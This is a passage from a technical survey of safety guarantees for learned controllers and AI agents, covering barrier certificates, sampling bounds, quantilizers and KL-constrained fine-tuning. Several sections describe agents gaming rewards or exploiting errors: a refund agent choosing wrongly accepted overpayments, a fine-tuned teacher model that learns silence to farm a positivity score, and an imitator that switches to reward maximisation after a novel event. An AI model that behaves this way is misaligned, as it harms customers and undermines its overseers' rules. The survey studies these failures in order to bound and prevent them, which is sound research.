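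Peruffo and colleagues print the third condition as "not rising" instead of "falling", which is slightly too weak to guarantee safety. Suppose *x* increases at a rate of 1 from −1 towards an unsafe region that starts at 1, and let *B* = *x*³. *B* is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region, and at *x* = 0, where *B* is zero, its rate of change, 3*x*², is also zero. All the printed conditions hold, yet the system enters the unsafe region. Later papers require *B* to fall strictly.

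*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) guards against such mistakes by using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that its conditions imply safety. Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from five existing tools. Some of these tools prove that a system settles down rather than that it avoids a region. The tools accepted certificates for 19 of the 51 systems they could handle, but only 11 passed when rechecked against the exact conditions. Four of the eight failures were inconclusive, because the solver could establish only that a slightly loosened version of the violation had a solution. In the paper's own tool, a language model proposes certificates, and solvers and Lean check them. This tool verified 81 of 105 systems.

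### Verifying a spacecraft's controller

The controller can also be a neural network. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. The state consists of two positions and two velocities, and the controller is trained with reinforcement learning.

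Ordinary training was unreliable in simulations of several network sizes, with 4,000 runs for each. Networks with two layers of 32 units always docked but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of runs. Networks with 64 units per layer obeyed it in 100% of runs, and those with 200 units per layer in 92%.

Mandal and colleagues then trained a controller and a certificate together, using a solver to find counterexamples. The certificate's value must also fall by a minimum amount at every step until the craft docks, which proves that it eventually does. The basic method succeeded in one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours. Setting the certificate's values by hand in the docking and unsafe regions left less to learn. All five attempts then succeeded for starting positions up to 2 metres away in each direction, taking a little under two hours on average. Two of five succeeded at 3 metres, and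 none at 4 or 5.

They then chained certificates to cover more distant starts. Once a controller has a proof for starts within 3 metres, the next controller only has to reach the region that this proof covers. A chain of five certificates covered starts up to 11 metres away. All five attempts at the final stage succeeded. The fastest runs took 5.7 hours in total, which is long for a system with four state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of only 20 units each.

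### Training until the loss proves safety

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller et al., 2026) eliminates the separate solver. The method passes whole sets of states through the network and computes a range guaranteed to contain every output. The training loss depends on the worst value in that range, so when the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state in those sets.

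In the opening example, the angle 20π*x* makes a full turn between *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.1, so *q* ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. A loss based on this range would be nonzero, even though a loss based on the samples would be zero. The computed range can be wider than the true one, which may prevent the method from proving a valid certificate. To limit this, the method repeatedly splits the domain and discards the parts where *B* cannot be zero, since the third condition does not apply there.

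In May 2026 Kranzlmüller and colleagues reported tests of a new method on 13 systems with 2 to 9 state variables. It succeeded in all ten runs on each system, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool based on counterexamples, succeeded in 70% of runs on a six-variable system and 80% on an eight-variable one. On the eight-variable system FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and the new method took 1.0, but on a two-variable system with an exponential term FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19.

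The perfect success rate depends partly on settings that the researchers chose for each system. When they varied the network and how they split the domain, success on the exponential system ranged from 0% to 90%. Results also depend on the choice of systems. When Cao and colleagues tried FOSSIL on 49 systems, it produced certificates for only 8. In a test by Alavi and colleagues, another counterexample-guided method took 47.5 seconds on a population model with two variables but failed to converge within 12 hours on one with three.

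### How learned certificates fail

Failures between training samples are the easiest to document. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes a network that was trained on a fixed set of pendulum states and violated its barrier condition on a denser test set. In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (2022), the first barrier for a driving model had violations on more than half of its boundary. Repeated retraining on counterexamples removed most of them, but a small part of the final barrier remained uncertified.

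A certificate can also fail at the edge of the domain that the solver checked. Peruffo and colleagues state their guarantee only for trajectories that stay inside the domain. In their eight-variable system, which Kranzlmüller and colleagues reuse, every variable starts near 1, and the last one falls at about 14,400 per second. In the newer version the domain ends at −2.2, so the system leaves it after about 0.0002 seconds. The system may well be safe after that, but the certificate doesn't prove it. In the older version, as printed, the unsafe set lies entirely outside the domain, so no trajectory inside the domain could reach it, with or without a certificate.

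In *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) generate certificates for a car as it drives. A trained network proposes each certificate and a solver checks it. This method had a 99% success rate, compared with 78% when using FOSSIL directly. They warn that their guarantee has the same limit, since it holds only while the car stays inside a region estimated from simulations. Mandal and colleagues avoid the problem by declaring everything outside a slightly larger square unsafe, so their proof also shows that the spacecraft cannot leave the square.

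A certificate can also fail because it requires an action the machine cannot take. The car's function in the previous section, *h* = *d* − *v*²/8, requires the brakes to slow the car by 4 metres per second every second at the edge of the certified set. On a wet road the brakes might slow it by only 3. At 20 metres per second, *h* would then fall by 5 per second at the edge even under full braking, and the car would leave the set. A solver can find this failure only if the designer gives it the wet-road limit. Mandal and colleagues include the thrusters' limit of 1 newton in each direction, and *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) checks its functions against stated sets of actions and disturbances. But Cao and colleagues note that existing benchmarks tend to avoid limits on actions, so good results on them may not carry over to real machines.

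The model of the dynamics can be wrong even when the limits are right. The spacecraft proof uses a linear approximation of orbital motion and a mass of 12 kilograms. With a mass of 15 kilograms, the same thrusters would produce a fifth less acceleration, and the proof would no longer apply. The proof also covers only the moments when the model updates the state, so by itself it does not rule out a brief violation between updates. Alavi and colleagues need no equations, but their certificate applies to a simulator.

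Finally, the unsafe set can be wrong. In Yang and Sibai's quadrotor experiment, a barrier function trained on labels inferred from demonstrations led to many more collisions than one trained on the true labels. Neither function had a proof, so imperfect training may account for some of the difference. A solver could have removed errors in training, but not errors in the labels.

### When the unsafe set is itself learned

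A solver proves that a certificate holds for a stated unsafe set and model. Let *U* be the true set of forbidden states and *Û* the set a learner inferred from demonstrations. If the solver uses *Û*, the proof shows that the system never enters *Û*. The system may still enter states that are in *U* but not in *Û*, which are the learned boundary's false acceptances. False refusals, which are states in *Û* but not in *U*, can make a certificate harder to find, but they do not make it unsafe.

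Suppose the learner puts the edge of a forbidden zone 2 metres too far down the road. A designer measures *d* to that edge, and the solver correctly proves that the car can always stop by that point. The car may then stop at the learned edge, 2 metres inside the real forbidden zone. Further searching cannot reveal the mistake, because a state counts as a violation only if it conflicts with *Û*. The search can even make the problem worse, because it also uses *Û* to label each new training point.

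Whether the proof carries over to the true set therefore depends on what the designer knows about the learned boundary. If *Û* is everything outside a closure, and the closure's two premises hold, *Û* contains all of *U*, so the proof carries over. If the designer knows only that no forbidden state lies more than 2 metres outside *Û*, enlarging *Û* by 2 metres in every direction restores the guarantee, provided that a certificate still exists for the enlarged set. A guarantee that at most 1% of states are false acceptances is much less useful, because the controller might spend all its time in that 1%.

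### A proof from a single trajectory

*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to remove one of these dependencies. It verifies systems whose equations it treats as unknown, using one recorded trajectory of six or seven points.

They assume that the next state is *A* · *D*(*x*), where *D*(*x*) is a known list of terms, such as *x*₁ or sin²(*x*₁), and *A* is an unknown table of coefficients. Let *D*₀ be the matrix of these terms along the recording, and *X*₁ the matrix of the states that followed. Then *X*₁ = *A* · *D*₀. If no term in the recording is a combination of the others, there is a matrix *Q* for which *D*₀ · *Q* is the identity, so

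*X*₁ · *Q* = *A* · *D*₀ · *Q* = *A*.

The recording thus determines every coefficient exactly, and a solver can check a certificate against the recovered equations.

Wooding and colleagues also loosen the certificate's conditions. In their main example, *B* may rise by up to 0.1 in one step as long as it is no higher after two steps than at the start. Initial states have *B* at or below zero and unsafe states have *B* above 0.1, so the temporary rise cannot take the system from an initial state into an unsafe one. The solver found a counterexample to the first candidate. After the researchers added 20 points near it and retrained, the solver accepted the second candidate. This second candidate fails the ordinary condition, which allows no temporary rise.

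The proof assumes that the list contains every term in the true equations, that the measurements have no noise, and that the recording is varied enough to separate the terms. It also extends the equations far beyond the data. The proof covers values of *x*₁ from −2 to 2, but in a simulation of the example from its stated starting point, *x*₁ stays between about 0.48 and 0.61 during the recording. Over such a narrow range, the four terms that depend on *x*₁ are all nearly straight lines, so even slight measurement noise could lead to very different coefficients. Wooding and colleagues say that the method could be extended to noisy data.

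A missing term can be harder to notice than noise. A robot might halve its distance from the centre of a corridor at every step, except beyond 2 metres, where the floor is icy and the distance grows by half. A recording of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 metres fits the equation "next distance = 0.5 × distance" perfectly. If states beyond 3 metres are unsafe, a solver can use this equation to prove that every start within 2.5 metres is safe. But a robot that starts at 2.5 metres will be at 3.75 metres after one step, which is unsafe.

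The method therefore assumes that the terms of the equations are known, rather than the equations themselves. The designers still have to specify the unsafe set. If they learned that set from demonstrations, recovering the equations perfectly would not remove its false acceptances.

### Exact proof and random sampling

When a solver can't finish, a designer can accept a probabilistic guarantee instead. In the scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi applied to control design in a 2006 paper, the designer draws random cases and requires the condition to hold in all of them. This gives an upper bound on the probability that the condition fails in a new case from the same distribution.

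For a finished certificate, the calculation is short. If the condition fails with probability *ε* or more, the chance that *N* fresh, independent samples all pass is at most (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. With *ε* = 0.1%, about 13,800 samples bring this chance down to one in a million. More samples are necessary if the designer also used them to choose the certificate. When the choice is a convex optimisation problem with *m* adjustable parameters, it is enough to have

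*N* ≥ (2/*ε*)(ln(1/*β*) + *m*),

where *β* is the tolerated chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10 parameters and the same tolerances, that is about 47,600 samples. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so its designer would normally test the finished network on fresh samples and use the first formula.

Neither figure depends on how many variables the state has, unlike the number needed to cover a region. Random samples would also quickly expose the failure in the cosine example. It occurs on half of all states, so 20 random samples would miss it less than once in a million tries.

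Random samples are much less likely to find a small region of failures than a large one. In six dimensions, a cube a tenth as wide as the domain takes up a millionth of its volume. If the condition fails only in that cube, 13,800 uniformly random samples will miss it about 98.6% of the time. The scenario guarantee would still be correct, since the share of failures is far below 0.1%. But a controller that passes through the cube on every run would always meet the failure. An exact proof that the condition holds over the whole domain rules this out.

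Sampling whole runs tests the states that the controller actually reaches. If none of the spacecraft's 4,000 simulated runs had broken the speed limit, the designer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.075% of runs from the same starting distribution would break it. This would be weak evidence about starting positions that the distribution rarely produces, and it would apply to the real spacecraft only if the simulator is accurate. Testing the real spacecraft would remove that assumption, but the spacecraft could break the speed limit during a test.

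Some researchers report averages without any such bound. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) scores a learned barrier by how well it meets its conditions on average over states. The paper found a trade-off between this score and the share of states the barrier marks as safe. A barrier that marks no state as safe can be valid everywhere, so the score is informative only alongside that share. The usual reinforcement learning performance measures did not reliably distinguish better barriers from worse ones.

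Wooding and colleagues suggest replacing the solver with the scenario approach for larger systems. The guarantee would then cover most randomly drawn states instead of every state in the domain, and errors in the learned unsafe set would remain a problem. A sampled state that is wrongly left out of that set would count as a success, so drawing more samples would make the designer more confident without correcting the labels.

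## Allowing for optimisation and repeated use

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 settlements the refund agent could offer a customer is forbidden but lies inside the learned boundary. If the agent offers one at random, the risk is 0.1%. If it generates 5,000 independent proposals and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of them is a false acceptance is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

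Whether the agent picks the wrongly accepted settlement depends on the score. If the score were unrelated to the rule, the agent would choose a forbidden settlement no more often than any other, and the risk would stay at about 0.1%. But if the agent's training rewards pleasing customers, settlements that pay too much will tend to score best, and the agent will nearly always choose one. To cut the chance of encountering a wrongly accepted settlement to 1%, the shop would need an error rate of about 1 in 500,000.

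*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, illustrates the difference with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Somebody picking at random will almost certainly get a good apple, but somebody optimising as hard as possible may end up choosing among only bad ones.

Stopping at the first accepted proposal exploits errors in the boundary less than keeping the highest-scoring one, but most accepted proposals can still be wrong if right ones are rare. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that rewrite a program until it passes a set of tests. Suppose that on an easy task 10% of attempts are right and 1% are wrong but pass anyway. Then 1 in 11 accepted programs is wrong, however many attempts the model is allowed. If only 0.1% of attempts are right on a hard task,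 and 1% are still wrong but pass, 10 in 11 accepted programs are wrong, so extra attempts mostly replace no answer with a wrong one. When the researchers penalised wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. For a weak model it could be zero.

### Limiting how far choices depart from ordinary ones

An error rate measured on ordinary cases is still informative under optimisation if the optimisation doesn't make any choice much more likely than usual. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, worked out the arithmetic in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*.

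Let *b*(*x*) be the natural distribution, such as how often staff would offer settlement *x*, and let *d*(*x*) be how often the agent offers it. Suppose that no settlement is more than 2ᵘ times as likely under *d* as under *b*. Taylor calls the smallest such *u* the "bits of unnaturalness" of *d*. If *c*(*x*) is the cost of a settlement and is never negative, then

the sum of all *d*(*x*)*c*(*x*) ≤ the sum of all 2ᵘ*b*(*x*)*c*(*x*) = 2ᵘ × the natural expected cost.

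The proof works for every such cost function, so the designer doesn't need to know which settlements are forbidden. If *c* is 1 for forbidden settlements and 0 for the rest, the result bounds how often the agent makes a forbidden one. With *u* = 3, the agent does so at most 8 times as often as staff do.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that draws *N* proposals from *b* and keeps the best. It can choose *x* only if *x* is among them, which has a probability of at most *N* × *b*(*x*). If a mistake has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of appearing in each draw, an agent that makes 100 draws will choose it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. With 5,000 draws and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

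Taylor later proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed around this limit. It ranks the possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share of the natural distribution. *New paper* (2015), a blog post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarises the results. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% has an expected cost of at most 100 times that of the natural distribution, and no other strategy with the same limit achieves more expected utility. This is because, if no action may have more than 100 times its natural probability, expected utility is highest when the highest-ranked actions get exactly that much and the others get none.

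So if staff would cause some harm in one decision in a million, this quantilizer causes it in at most one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances (the union bound), so over 1,000 decisions the risk is at most 10%. Over 10,000 decisions the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk.

This calculation assumes that a single decision causes the harm. Suppose an agent types a ten-digit code that opens a safe, and the natural distribution picks each digit at random. Random typing has a 1 in 10 billion chance of opening the safe. A quantilizer that picks each digit from the top 10% has only one option each time, so if the right digits have the highest utility, it always opens the safe, even though no digit is more than 10 times as likely as usual. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

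A designer can avoid this by applying the limit to the whole sequence. An agent that picks at random from the top 10% of complete codes has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of entering the right one. In the shop example, the agent would likewise pick a plan for all 1,000 decisions from the top 1% of such plans. The 10% bound would then hold, and comparable bounds would cover harms that build up over many refunds. But the agent would gain much less from optimising, because a plan in the top 1% overall need not contain many decisions that are individually in the top 1%.

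### What the bound leaves out

Taylor points out that a limit on unnaturalness can leave an agent unable to do much. Any new way of making burritos produces burritos that the old way was unlikely to produce. Most of these are harmless, but the limit can't separate them from the dangerous ones, so a strict limit forces the agent to make near copies of what it has seen.

Butterfly effects are another difficulty. Making one burrito might change the course of history for the worse, but it is equally likely to change it for the better, so ordinarily the two cancel out. With a single bit of unnaturalness, the agent can double the probability of every harmful burrito and drop the beneficial ones. This only doubles the expected harm, as the bound allows, but it removes the benefits that offset that harm. The post *when to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee works when the designer has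 overlooked only losses. If the overlooked effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

Taylor considers repeated sampling a bigger issue. Many burritos drawn from *d* could together reveal most of *d*, and *d* itself could contain a dangerous message even if no single burrito does. She suggests also limiting how unnatural the process that produces *d* can be, but doesn't work out the details.

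The bound's usefulness also depends on how safe the natural distribution is. If staff make a particular forbidden refund once in 200 decisions, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% may make it half the time. Stuart Armstrong's *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017) describes a subtler problem with the distribution. A burst of cosmic rays raises the level of radioactive carbon in food while a system is collecting sample burritos, and the system learns that burritos have this level. By the time it makes its own, the radiation has faded and ordinary burritos no longer match what it learned. Some of the samples also contained scraps of tin foil, so the system has learned that burritos may contain metal. It could therefore reach the learned level by filling a burrito with tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon, raising the radioactive share.

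Taylor replied that such burritos would surely be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong answered that they were unnatural but not ruled out, whereas the wrong level of radioactivity ruled out every normal burrito. He added that he should perhaps have chosen a better example.

An example with invented numbers shows that both had a point. Suppose the learned distribution gives all ordinary burritos together a probability of 10⁻¹², because of their radioactivity, and all those containing the machines 10⁻⁹. If the system can make only ordinary burritos, sampling from what it can make has about 40 bits of unnaturalness. Allowing the machines lowers this to about 30 bits, but 99.9% of the burritos then contain them, so it would be dangerous to treat the lower number as safer. Taylor's bound is still correct, since it allows a cost about a billion times the natural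 one. A limit of 20 bits would have stopped the system in both cases.

### Penalising average divergence

Designers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning often use a weaker constraint. They penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy *π* from a base policy *β*, usually a model trained to imitate human text:

KL(*π*‖*β*) = the sum of all *π*(*x*) ln(*π*(*x*)/*β*(*x*)).

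The KL divergence, measured here in nats, is the average over the new policy's actions of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each action is than under the original policy. An average can hide a large change in the probability of a rare action. Suppose the original policy takes some action once in a million decisions. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of the original policy's actions has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and takes that action with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Another policy with the same divergence can take it 38% of the time.

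Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the reward can grow without limit while the true value of the outputs stays the same, even with a tiny divergence from the base policy. Heavy-tailed means that extreme errors are not very rare. Suppose the base policy produces an output with a mistaken reward of a million once in 10¹² tries. Raising that to once in 100,000 adds 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimising under a weaker penalty on divergence produces better outputs.

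Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those models, though Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of true value.

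### When the imitator is itself uncertain

The KL penalty has another weakness, which remains even if the designer keeps the divergence small. The base policy imitates people imperfectly, so an agent can stay close to it without staying close to them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose staff never approve a certain kind of refund, but a model of them gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of staff from the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model is excellent by the usual measure. But an agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from staff, because it sometimes approves the refund.

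Their main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could have produced the records and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that describes how staff behave, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event, such as the first refund request in a foreign currency, and then acts to maximise reward. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two programs. If the longer program needs *Δ* extra bits, its weight stays at least 2^(−*Δ*) times that of the shorter one. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward, with a total divergence of about *Δ* bits.

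With *Δ* = 200, for example, the divergence is about 139 nats. Spread over a million later actions, that is 0.00014 nats per action. A designer who monitors only this average would hardly notice it. More demonstrations help very little. They include the simplest new events, which are then no longer new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

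The theorem is about an ideal learner that no computer can run, and it matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. So Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers capped the teacher's total divergence from the unmodified model at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

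The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence brought a steady reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the model itself assigned a high probability to further silence. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. A language model used as a judge rated the original teacher above the 20-nat one in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat one in 85%.

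A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to guarantee an event to which the model assigns a probability of about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. Longer conversations with the same total budget had lower divergence per token, but silence was about as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20. The researchers therefore recommend monitoring total divergence.

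The experiment supports only part of the theory. In it, an agent used a small budget to switch an imitator to simple, non-human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the best-rewarded policies are generally simple. The resulting teacher was also unhelpful rather than dangerous.

### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues would replace the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose three plausible models of staff put the chance of approving a request at 0%, 1% and 60%, and so the chance of refusing it at 100%, 99% and 40%. The imitator never approves the request, refuses it 40% of the time and asks a person 60% of the time.

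If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator, and the agent still cannot take an action the demonstrator would never take. The agent also asks for help less often over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to a finite number. For example, if the probability of asking at decision *t* were *t*^(−0.4), the agent would ask about 6,600 times in its first million decisions.

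When Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody knew how to compute this imitator efficiently. They suggest approximating it with a collection of models, but are reluctant to endorse this approach where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related method that works with existing models. It draws an output from one of *k* models chosen at random, then compares the probabilities that all *k* models give that output. The chance of accepting it is the average of the *s* lowest probabilities divided by the average of all *k*. If one of three models gives an output a probability of 30% and the other two give it one in a million, then with *s* = 2 the method accepts it about once in 100,000 times. After *R* rejections it abstains.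 The risk on each prompt is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. With *R* = 10 and an average risk of one in a million, that is at most 1 in 100,000 per prompt, or 1% over 1,000 prompts. The method protects against a flaw in a minority of models, but if the shop trained every model on the same approvals, they could all share the same false acceptances.

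One reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper objected that staying close to human behaviour stops working once somebody wants an AI to do what people can't. Someone replied that where past rewards are a reliable guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The counterargument was that people's approval can extend to more new situations than their behaviour can. A person could sensibly reward a won chess game, a safe journey or a cure for malaria, even if it involved steps they would never have taken.

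The chess example shows why a designer might accept unfamiliar steps, and Cohen and colleagues concede that their method could limit superhuman performance. But chess has fixed rules that exclude harmful moves, whereas a cure for malaria has side effects. A judge's approval of the result protects people only from the side effects that the judge notices, and searching through unfamiliar methods makes unnoticed side effects more likely.

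### Errors that build up without a search

An agent can also move outside its training data without searching for anything. A driving system that imitates people may steer slightly too far left and reach a position that few demonstrations cover. Its next action is then less reliable and may take it further from the demonstrations.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast the loss from an imitator's mistakes can grow. Suppose the imitator errs with probability *ε* per step in the states that the expert visits, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the task has *T* steps. The chance of a first mistake is at most *Tε*, and a mistake can spoil at most *T* steps, so the expected extra loss is at most *T*²*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1% and *T* = 100, this bound is 10, compared with 0.1 for 100 separate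 decisions with the same error rate. In some tasks, the loss does grow with the square of *T*.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, for a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner uses one policy for every step. The learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and must train by maximising the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's actions, as language models do.

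Robots can do much worse because their actions are continuous, so the imitator almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that would settle down if left alone. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and what stabilises one destabilises the other. The result applies to smooth policies with no randomness, or with the same randomness in every state. Imitation avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread out enough, which is another reason to record recoveries as well as good driving.

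Many robots now carry out several actions before choosing again, a practice called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that this reduces the growth of error but does not end it. Without chunking, error over 20 steps can grow in the worst case by a factor of about 2²⁰, or a million. With chunks of four actions, the factor is still on the order of 5⁵, or about 3,000.

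If a language-model agent's errors are independent, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls this calculation a useful starting point but not an established law. It cites a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and seldom recovered, so a good average can hide a few disastrous runs.

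The standard remedy is to collect demonstrations in the states the learner reaches. In Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, the learner acts, an expert records the right action for each of those states, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. If one mistake adds at most *u* to the total loss once the expert takes over, the extra loss is about *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate in the learner's states. With *u* = 3 and the earlier figures, that is 0.3 instead of 10. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) adapts the idea to programming agents by letting the trained model start a task and a stronger model finish it.

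The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before. The learner also has to reach unfamiliar states before anyone can correct it there. Where those states are dangerous, the designer needs a simulator or an expert who can take control in time.

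## Detecting departure from the data and extending the boundary

Without a simulator or an expert ready to take over, a designer can try to keep the system in states like those the demonstrators visited. The simplest way is to estimate the density of the demonstrations and forbid any action whose density falls below a limit. But an action that is common in the demonstrations can still lead to a state where every available action is rare.

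Suppose the recordings of a warehouse robot often stop just after it enters aisle A, which is one-way. Entering A makes up 3% of all recorded steps, but no later step in A makes up more than 0.01%. Entering aisle C makes up 1%, and every step after that makes up at least 0.5%. A rule that permits only steps making up at least 0.1% of the recordings would allow every step through C. It would also let the robot enter A, but would then forbid every action the robot could take.

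### Looking ahead along the trajectory

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, replace the density with a score that takes later steps into account. If *P* is the density of the demonstrations, the score of taking action *a*₀ in state *s*₀ is

*G*(*s*₀, *a*₀) = the minimum, over all later actions, of the maximum of −log *P*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) over all steps *t* ≥ 0.

Since −log *P* is large where demonstrations are rare, *G* measures the rarest step the system will have to take even if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. *G* is at least −log 0.0001 for entering A and at most −log 0.005 for entering C, so a limit of −log 0.001 rules out A and permits C. Whenever *G* is at most −log *c*, some sequence of actions keeps the density at *c* or above forever. A control barrier function gives the same kind of assurance about a set of safe states.

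To compute *G*, the method starts from −log *P* and repeatedly raises any score below the best score available at the next state. Each round extends the calculation one step further ahead.

Planning several steps ahead under an ordinary density limit doesn't solve the problem. Kang and colleagues prove that for every planning horizon there is a dataset on which this approach fails, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the density perfectly, because the rare steps can lie just beyond the horizon.

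In practice, the designer has to learn *G* from the same recordings. Kang (2022) acknowledges in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* that the learned function can itself be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The theoretical guarantee also weakens over time if training discounts later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a density limit of 0.1, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is below 0.002, before allowing for learning errors.

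The designer still has to set the limit. In tests with a simulated one-legged robot, a loose limit led to falls and a strict one left the robot standing still. With a limit in between, it hopped to its target.

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to robots that see only camera images. One neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, which serves as the state, and another learns how actions change that state. The barrier function is trained to be positive at demonstrated states and negative at states just outside them. To find these outside states, the researchers train an imitator on the demonstrations and draw random actions. They keep the actions the imitator would be unlikely to take, predict the state each would lead to one step later, and label those states unsafe.

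In a driving simulator, a controller that always drove straight ahead was in collision with a wall 81% of the time. The learned filter reduced this to 1.6%. A filter that only rejected actions the imitator rated unlikely reduced it to 8.8% at its strictest setting, and it changed the controller's actions much more.

Castañeda and colleagues say that nothing guarantees the system will stay in distribution, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at sampled points. The unsafe labels are also rough, since an unusual action can lead to an ordinary state. Functions of this kind did badly in Yang and Sibai's quadrotor test.

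### Penalising unfamiliar states or forbidding them

Two methods from 2026 build the preference for familiar states into the policy itself. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use a penalty. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability *φ* that a state came from the demonstrations. In effect, each step then earns

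*φ* × (task reward) + (1 − *φ*) × log *φ*.

With a task reward of 1, the agent receives about 0.89 in a state with *φ* = 0.9 and about −1.97 in a state with *φ* = 0.1. But a task reward above about 21 would make the second state worth visiting too. To prevent this, SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the action a demonstrator took in a similar state. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that this ordering holds if the classifier outputs only yes or no, but their classifier outputs a probability.

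SafeQIL was trained on 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The cost in the table measures rule-breaking, and it was zero for the demonstrators.

| Task | Cost with no safety training | Cost with SafeQIL | Reward with SafeQIL | Demonstrators' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 49 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 392 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
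| Pushing a box | 245 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

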